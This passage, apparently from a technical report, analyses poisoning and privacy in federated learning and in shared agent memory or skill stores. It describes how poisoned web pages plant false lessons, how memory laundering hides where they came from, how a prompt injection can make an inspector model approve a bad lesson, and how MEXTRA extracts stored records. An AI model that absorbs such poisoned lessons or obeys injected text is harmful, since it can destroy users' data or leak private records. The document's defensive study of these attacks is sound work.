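FedRecover, which Cao, Jia and colleagues published in 2022, asks even less of the clients. In most rounds the server estimates what each honest client would have sent:

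$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + H_k\,(\hat\theta_t - \theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the original model in round $t$, $\hat\theta_t$ is the rebuilt one, and $H_k$ approximates how the client's update changes with the parameters. The errors in these estimates accumulate, so the clients compute real updates in the first rounds, at intervals after that, and at the end.

Both methods need a lot of storage. With four bytes per parameter, 100 clients per round and 1,000 rounds, the saved updates take up 400 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters and 400 terabytes for one with a billion. The operator must also know which clients were malicious, since any attacker it misses will take part in the rebuilding.

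Approximate machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of the poison by adjusting the poisoned model, which would take less computation than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models. They failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with generous amounts of computation. The models were not trained with federated learning, but there is little reason to expect better results there, since the operator cannot see the training data.

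### The descendants of a lesson

Deleting an entry from a lesson store is easy and removes it completely for agents that search the store, but copies may survive elsewhere. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that the memory system Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history file. This is a serious failure for a user who wants a secret erased, but a poisoned lesson in such a file does no harm unless an agent reads the file or someone restores its contents.

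The bigger problem is what agents and the curator have already made from the entry. The curator may have merged it into other entries. An agent may have turned it into a reusable skill, or into a migration script in the company's code. Other agents may have followed it, finished their tasks, and contributed lessons of their own. The script is outside the store, so cleaning the store does not remove it. The script could also bring the lesson back, because an assistant like Copilot, which checks memories against the current code, would find a script that supports leaving out the backup.

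In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such descendants using skills that were faulty but not malicious. Over five rounds, an agent wrote skills from its own sessions and kept all of them. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks rose from 48% to 62% in the third round, then fell to 50% as the collection grew to 179 skills. Removing the eight skills that had caused harm recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost, while removing their descendants too recovered 6.7. In one case, a bad skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file had led to two more, on merging and on reordering changes. These two remained after the first was removed, and four of seven related tasks still failed.

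With only 50 tasks, the success rates have margins of error of about 15 points, so the exact shares are not very informative. The two remaining skills are better evidence that deleting the original may not be enough.

### How far one lesson can spread

Suppose the company's store holds 1,000 lessons. Every night the curator sorts them into batches of ten and rewrites each lesson using the other nine in its batch. One poisoned lesson can affect all ten lessons in its batch on the first night. If those ten go into different batches on the second night, they can affect 100 lessons, and on the third night all 1,000. With random batches this takes one night longer, because some affected lessons land in the same batch. The expected number of affected lessons is then 10 after the first night, 96 after the second, about 640 after the third, and practically all after the fourth.

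Most of these entries may be sound, but an operator can tell from the records only that the curator saw the poisoned text, not whether it influenced the entries. Deleting every entry that the text might have influenced would delete the whole store.

Ameur and colleagues measured this drawback in a system designed for privacy. The system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all the texts the model had in view when it wrote the memory. When a user asks the assistant to forget a message, the system destroys that message's key. Memories derived from the message can then no longer be read, even in backups, and nobody has to find them first.

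If a memory depends on $f$ messages and users withdraw a random fraction $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f .$$

With $p = 1\%$, a memory that depends on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one that depends on 180 has a 16% chance. Ameur and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters to compare two ways of writing memories from ten long conversations. In the first, the model summarised whole sessions and also received earlier summaries, and in the second it received only four messages at a time. They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by how well the words matched the correct answer.

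| | Whole sessions | Four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after writing the lost memories again | 27.9 | 31.8 |

A less cautious rule counted only the three most similar texts as a memory's sources. It lost fewer memories but missed some descendants. After the system had forgotten 71 planted secrets, the subjects of 13 were still readable in later summaries, compared with none under the cautious rule. Embeddings are therefore a risky way to trace a poisoned lesson.

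These results suggest that a curator should work with few texts at a time and avoid merging what it has already merged. If the company's curator started from the original lessons every night and discarded the previous night's versions, one poisoned lesson could never affect more than ten entries. It would have to keep the originals, and it would probably find fewer connections between distant subjects.

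### What a provenance record must hold

To trace descendants, the store needs *provenance*, a record of where each lesson came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* calls this record complete if it leads back through every intermediate version to the original entries. For each version of an entry, the company would have to record:

- the sessions behind it, with the agent, operator and model involved;
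- the outside sources that those sessions read, with a copy or fingerprint of each, since an attacker can change a page later;
- the exact versions of all earlier lessons that the writer had in view;
- the later sessions that retrieved the entry, and what the agents did in them.

FedSkillGit already keeps part of such a record, because its edits arrive as traceable commits. The last item is also needed for undoing actions.

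Summarising destroys this information unless the system stores it separately from the text. For example, an agent that believed the web page's false claim that a database service makes its own backups may write the claim down as a lesson without naming the page, as if the agent had established it itself. If the company later learns that the page was poisoned, a search of the store for the page's address will not find this lesson.

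In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), language models condensed material from outside sources into memories, without instructions to record its source. In cases based on a common benchmark for attacks on agents, 95.8 to 100% of the malicious material came out looking like the user's own history, an established procedure or a confirmation. This happened even where few of the attacks led to a harmful action.

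Asking the model that writes memory entries to label their sources may not help. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which other people's statements enter an agent's memory as its own user's. It reports that when three memory systems had to label whose statements they were storing, one attributed 92.4% of the entries to its own user and the other two attributed all of them.

Labels on stored memories need to be accurate. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory in which another person's login details had replaced the user's. Labelling each login with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, but naming the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back. Xu and colleagues therefore have the platform record each memory's source, trust level and history of changes in fields that the model cannot edit.

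These fields must also persist between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested an existing defense that labels untrusted text within a session. After an agent saved a document and another session retrieved it, the label was missing in 101 of 110 cases. Storing the label with the document blocked the attack in 107 cases.

### Rollback, tracing and re-deriving

An operator can remove a lesson's influence in three ways:

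| Method | What it needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback: restore a saved copy of the store | A copy from before the poison arrived | Every honest lesson since then |
| Tracing: remove the lesson and its descendants | Complete provenance | Honest lessons whose writer had the poison in view |
| Re-deriving: write the lessons again from clean sessions | The original sessions, and a way to tell which are clean | Lessons whose sessions are missing or contaminated |

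Rollback is the simplest method because it requires no knowledge of how the poison spread. In the case Shang and colleagues describe, the skills were text and the model had not changed, so restoring the collection from the third round should have brought back the agent's 62% success rate. This contradicts their claim that no later clean-up could have restored the lost performance. The agent would have lost the 74 skills it added after that round, good and bad. It would probably also have kept the faulty skill for resolving conflicts, which dated from the third round.

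The operator must therefore know when the poison arrived. If the company's store gains 20 lessons a day and the bad entry is a month old, rollback loses 600 lessons. A restored copy can also bring back entries the company has since deleted for other reasons, so *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* requires that a rollback reapply all later deletions.

Tracing keeps more, but after a few nights of merging, every entry may be a possible descendant of the poisoned lesson, and deleting them all would leave nothing. The operator can limit the loss by suspending possible descendants instead of deleting them. The survey describes a system called Zep Agent Skills, which hides a skill from search when someone deletes a session record that supports it and restores the skill once it has been repaired. However, if every entry counts as a possible descendant, an attacker could use suspension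 to shut down the store by planting a lesson and then making sure the company finds it.

Re-deriving lessons can recover most of what the other methods lose. The company could restore the copy from a month ago, then distil lessons again from the clean sessions since then, without repeating the tasks. Ameur and colleagues rewrote the lost summaries of 169 sessions in 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and answer quality returned to its earlier level. They used conversations and a small model, so long agent sessions would take more time.

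The company can do this only if it has kept the original sessions, which reduces privacy. It also has to leave out sessions in which an agent retrieved the bad entry, because distilling them could produce the same lesson again. None of the three methods will have a lasting effect if the lesson came from a web page that agents can still read. In that case, the company has to block the page or reject lessons that rely on it.

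### Actions that nobody can take back

None of these methods changes anything outside the store. The survey notes the same limit for ChronoMem, which restores earlier versions of an agent's whole memory. The survey also describes a method that traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and repeats only those steps. Some of the faults came back, and effects outside the system still had to be handled separately.

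For the company, the useful record is the list of sessions that retrieved the entry. Suppose it lists 40 migrations and, according to the logs, 31 of those agents made a backup anyway. Seven of the other nine databases are intact, so the company can check them and back them up now. The other two migrations failed and destroyed data. Removing the lesson will not restore those data, but the company may be able to rebuild some of them from older copies or other systems.

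## Privacy of sessions and inspection of lessons

To rebuild its lessons after an attack, the company needs the original sessions, which may contain customers' names, passwords and contracts. Keeping more of this data lets the company check and repair more lessons, but also means more can leak. Federated learning has the same conflict. It is meant to let data stay with their owners, but most defenses against poisoning require inspecting what each client sends.

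### What an update reveals

A model update contains no raw data, but a server can often infer something about the data from it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard. Common next-word prediction models have at least one parameter per word that changes only if the user has typed that word, so the server could read a list of recently typed words from a single update.

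Classifiers can reveal their training labels in a similar way. The last layer of a typical classifier has a parameter for each class $c$, whose gradient over $n$ training images is

$$g_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_{i,c} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\big),$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for image $i$, and the last term is 1 if $c$ is the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Images of other classes only add positive amounts, so a negative value proves that the client has an image of class $c$. For example, suppose a client has one drawing of a sun, and the model rates it 70% sun, 20% star and 10% cloud. The three values are −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, which gives the label away.

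In *Federated Art Chase*, a server used this to recover the complete set of labels from one client's update, though the attack needed careful tuning. The drawings it reconstructed looked like typical members of their class, not like the private originals. When the server received only the average of five or ten clients' updates, its estimate of how many drawings had each label was 75% accurate, below the 80% it would have reached by assuming equal numbers for every label.

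### Masks that cancel

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. Bonawitz and colleagues published the full version in 2017, and *DisAgg* (2026) calls it the first practical protocol of this kind.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 7, 3 and 5. All calculations wrap around at 100, so 132 becomes 32 and −25 becomes 75. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. A and B choose 40, A and C choose 85, and B and C choose 12.

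| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +40 + 85 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −40 + 12 | 75 |
| C | 5 | −85 − 12 | 8 |

The server adds 32, 75 and 8 to get 115, which is 15 modulo 100. This is the sum of the updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Each message on its own is effectively random. For a real model, each pair of clients agrees on one short secret, from which both generate the same long list of masks.

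Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out before sending its message, the server is left with 32 + 75 = 107, which still contains the masks 85 and 12 that C's message would have cancelled. The clients therefore split their secrets into shares beforehand and exchange them. If enough clients remain, they can give the server their shares of C's secrets. The server then subtracts the two masks, 85 + 12 = 97, and gets 10, the sum for A and B.

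If C was only slow, the server can also remove the masks from C's message, 8, once it arrives, and read C's update. To prevent this, each client adds a private mask, another random number that it also splits into shares. For any client, the others reveal either its pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both.

Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Recovering the masks of lost clients is a major bottleneck in large groups, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021). In SecAgg+, a later version of the protocol, each client shares masks with only a few others, which reduces the server's overhead from the order of $N^2$ to $N\log N$ for $N$ clients.

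### Checking what the server cannot see

Suppose C is malicious and uses 80 instead of 5. It now sends 83, which looks no more suspicious than 8, and the sum rises from 15 to 90. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that under secure aggregation, an attacker can submit any parameters. The server cannot clip updates, compute their median, run Krum or calculate FLTrust's scores, because these all require access to individual updates.

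The range of permitted numbers gives little protection. It has to be large enough to hold the sum of all clients' values, so with $n$ clients, one client can send a value $n$ times the largest honest one. With 100 clients this is a factor of 100, as in the original model replacement attack.

Two systems, RoFL and EIFFeL, have each client prove that its hidden update obeys a size limit, using cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the numbers in the update. For example, C would have to prove that its number is at most 33, which it could not do if the number were 80. The proofs require extra computation from every client in every round, and the amount grows with the size of the model. If each of a million parameters has its own limit, each client must prove that a million numbers are within their limits.

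Such a proof gives the server the same protection as norm clipping, so it stops model replacement but not attacks that stay within the limit, such as the small, consistent shifts described by Baruch and colleagues and the backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted with photographs of Southwest planes. A client that trains honestly on poisoned labels may also pass.

The server could also use bucketing, which needs only the sums of small groups. But with 1,000 clients in groups of ten, each client's update would be combined with only nine others, and the 100 sums would reveal more than a single total. *Federated Art Chase* suggests that even groups of five can defeat some privacy attacks, but its results come from one simple task.

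Secure aggregation also needs a reasonably honest server. Bonawitz and colleagues consider servers that lie about which clients have dropped out, but leave arbitrarily malicious servers to their full paper. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes a server that invents clients. If B and C are fake, the server knows their updates are 3 and 5, and can subtract them from the total of 15 to get A's update, 7.

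Gilbert proposes adding noise to each update instead. If $n$ clients each add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 clients, noise of 0.1 in each parameter shrinks to 0.001, so clients can add enough to hide their data without harming the model much. He reports that this defeats the known reconstruction attacks if enough clients take part, and it is easier to implement than secure aggregation.

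The server can then see individual updates, but the noise makes honest ones harder to tell from malicious ones. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest updates had a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter and lay about 10 from their mean. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises this distance to about 100. An attacker who adds no noise can therefore shift every parameter ten times as far as before without standing out.

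### Lessons that quote their sources

A curator can read a lesson, which should make inspection easier, but so can everyone else who receives it. Yang and colleagues note in *Federated Agent Optimization* that a text can disclose a private record word for word, whereas an attacker has to reconstruct data from a model update. The lesson on migrations might mention that 412 customers of a certain bank had no country recorded. Removing the bank's name may not be enough, since even an abstract business rule can be a trade secret.

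Secure aggregation cannot hide lessons from a curator that has to merge them, because adding up masked sentences doesn't produce a lesson. It does work for the numbers that accompany lessons. In an example from Yang and colleagues, clients report how often they called a tool and how often it worked, and the server needs only the totals.

Clients in FedSkillGit could also hide their test scores and prove that each score lies between 0 and 1. The proof should take little computation, and it would stop any one of ten clients from moving the average by more than 0.1. It would not stop the false score of 1.00 in the earlier example, though, and with the scores hidden, the server could no longer take the median.

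Private details may also leak after a lesson has entered the store. MEXTRA, an attack published in 2025, extracts private records from an agent's memory by querying the agent. The agent has to read stored entries to use them, so a user may be able to make it repeat them. A company should therefore assume that anyone who can query its agents can obtain the lessons those agents retrieve, and should remove private details before adding a lesson to the store.

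### How much the text-sharing systems leak

FedSkillGit removes private details on the client, using a language model (the sanitiser) to replace names, file paths and similar details with placeholders. An auditor checks the result against a fixed list of private values from the client's training data and sends it back if any appear. In Lan and colleagues' test, 81% of commits passed the audit on the first attempt, compared with 33% without the sanitiser.

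These figures measure how often the sanitiser's output passes the auditor's check, not how much private information reaches the server. The auditor cannot recognise a value missing from its list, and the prompt used to make the list specifies a short one. The auditor could also miss a description that identifies a customer without giving the customer's name. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the server sees every commit, and that nothing limits what someone could infer from a series of accepted changes.

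Sanitising can also make a lesson less useful or even dangerous. "Migrating the orders table takes six hours" is no help once a placeholder has replaced the table's name. The rule that amounts are in thousands was safe only for the team that used it, and a sanitiser might remove that team's name to protect privacy.

To measure leakage in FederatedSkill, Yang and colleagues had a language model list 1,123 sensitive details in the records of 54 sessions, then checked other texts for those details. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared word for word in a text or if two other models both judged that the text revealed it.

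| Text | Sensitive details revealed |
|---|---|
| Plain summary of the session | 52.0% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
| Patch sent to the server | 5.1% |
| Skill library after the last round | 3.1% |
| Patch after merging | 0.1% |
| Unrelated patch, as a control | 0.1% |

The instructions for writing a patch tell the client's model to leave out task-specific values, which evidently helps a lot. But the server sees the patches before merging them, when they still reveal about one detail in 20. The whole library also reveals much more than a single merged patch.

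Yang and colleagues then placed six invented details, such as a social security number and a confidential project code, in each of nine sessions. None of the 54 reached a patch. They also had a language model try to reconstruct the original task from a patch. Its attempts had a similarity of 0.53 to the real task, compared with 0.36 for an unrelated patch and 0.80 for a plain summary. The result is about 40% of the way from the unrelated patch to the summary, though Yang and colleagues describe it as close to the unrelated patch.

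Yao and colleagues ran a similar reconstruction test on Federation over Text. An attacking model received the reasoning account from each of 23 office tasks and tried to recover the agent's input, including any documents. They measured word overlap, where 100% is a perfect match, and counted the items of personal information the attacker recovered.

| Shared text | Overlap with the original input | Personal items recovered |
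|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 67.8% | 26 |
| FederatedSkill | 20.3% | 11 |
| Federation over Text | 16.4% | 0 |

The 11 items recovered from FederatedSkill seem to conflict with its own test, in which no invented detail leaked. But the tests used different tasks, and a model told to leave out specific values may recognise a social security number more easily than a name in an ordinary email. Each team found no personal data leaking from its own system, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence than either result.

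Yao and colleagues stress that their tests do not show that privacy is guaranteed in general. For example, an account that mentions a file called "ai_blog.txt" reveals what the task was about.

### Sharing only what several cases support

A store can also refuse lessons that rest on too few cases. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, the client counts the records in its private data $\mathcal{D}$ that show the pattern described by lesson $z$. It sanitises and shares the lesson only if

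$$|\{e \in \mathcal{D} : e \text{ shows } z\}| \ge n_{\min}.$$

A lesson that describes 20 sessions is less likely to contain details of any one of them. But all 20 may have involved the same customer, so the client should count customers rather than sessions. The rule does not protect against a malicious client, because the client does the counting and can claim any number.

Anthropic's Clio, a 2024 system for studying how people use its model Claude, instead sets minimum sizes for groups of conversations. A central operator can count cases across many users without relying on any user's claim about the number. But to do so it needs access to the conversations, which the clients of a federated system want to avoid giving.

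A centrally enforced minimum number of supporting operators can make poisoning harder. If a lesson needs support from five operators, an attacker with one account cannot meet the requirement alone, but an attacker with five Sybils can meet it without any honest support. A lesson planted through a poisoned web page can also meet it if hundreds of honest agents have read the page.

Sybils can also defeat privacy protection. An attacker who wants to know whether any company contributing to the store uses a certain unreleased product can submit a lesson about it from four accounts. If the store publishes the lesson, a fifth contributor must have confirmed it, so the attacker learns that another company uses the product.

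Requiring a minimum number of cases means that honest users get warnings about rare faults late or never. If a fault deletes a customer table about every ten days, as in the earlier example, a minimum of five cases delays the warning by about 50 days, and five tables are gone by then. The tenth agent's warning about removing fields would not appear at all, because it rests on a single case.

A formal guarantee of privacy has the same drawback. *Differential privacy* requires that a client's uploads hardly depend on any one session. For any set $S$ of possible uploads, and any two collections of sessions $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ that differ in one session, the random procedure $M$ that produces the uploads must satisfy

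$$\Pr[M(\mathcal{D}) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\mathcal{D}') \in S] + \delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ and a tiny $\delta$ mean strong privacy. If the client would never share a certain warning without a particular session, the probability on the right is zero, so with that session the client shares the warning with a probability of at most $\delta$.

The same inequality limits how much a single poisoned session can change what an honest client shares. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$, and the client would otherwise share a false lesson with a probability of one in a million. Each poisoned session can multiply this probability by at most $e \approx 2.7$, so an attacker needs at least 14 of them to make sharing certain. The limit does not apply to a malicious client, which can ignore the procedure. Yang and colleagues report in *Federated Agent Optimization* that none of the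 systems they reviewed that exchange text or rules uses a formal privacy mechanism.

### Who may inspect the session

An inspector often can't judge a lesson just by reading it. "An interrupted migration is safe to run again" may be an honest report, a hasty conclusion or an invention. To tell which, the inspector would want to see which tool the agent used, what happened to the data and which web pages the agent had read. These facts are in the session, which the contributor wants to keep private. FederatedSkill's server, for example, never receives the session.

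The contributor can inspect the session without showing it to anyone. This helps catch honest mistakes and relayed poison, since the contributor can see that a claim came from a web page and not from the agent's own work. It does not stop malicious contributors, who will approve their own lessons. Because the shared text is readable, a person can also check it for private details before sharing it.

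A third party that both sides trust, such as an auditing firm, could read the session and tell the curator only whether it supports the lesson. But the third party would see private data from every contributor, which would make it an attractive target. Gilbert warns that a third party may collude with the server or take a bribe, and that someone may compromise or impersonate it. If agents produce thousands of lessons a day, the firm would probably have to use a language model for most of the work.

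Protected hardware would let such a model read sessions that even the machine's owner cannot see. The hardware can use *remote attestation* to prove to a contributor which program it is running. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest this for exchanging keys in secure aggregation, where the code is small enough to audit publicly. A language model has billions of parameters, so a contributor who knows exactly which model is running still knows little about how it will judge a session. A session could also contain a prompt injection that gets the model to approve a bad lesson. If the model explains its verdict, the explanation may quote the private data.

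If the contributor controls the machine that recorded a session, neither the firm nor the hardware can verify that the session took place. Verification would require the agent itself to run in the protected hardware, or the contributor's platform to keep a provenance record that the contributor cannot alter. Even then, a real session may contain a false claim from a poisoned page.

For some lessons, the contributor could replace the session with a test case. The tenth agent's operator could send a small database with invented customers, a program that uses one of its fields, and a migration that removes the field. The curator could run the migration before and after deploying the new program and see the crash. The test case reveals no customer's data and works for a warning based on one incident. The contributor still chooses the case, so the curator would learn that the crash can happen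 under those conditions, but not how often those conditions occur elsewhere.
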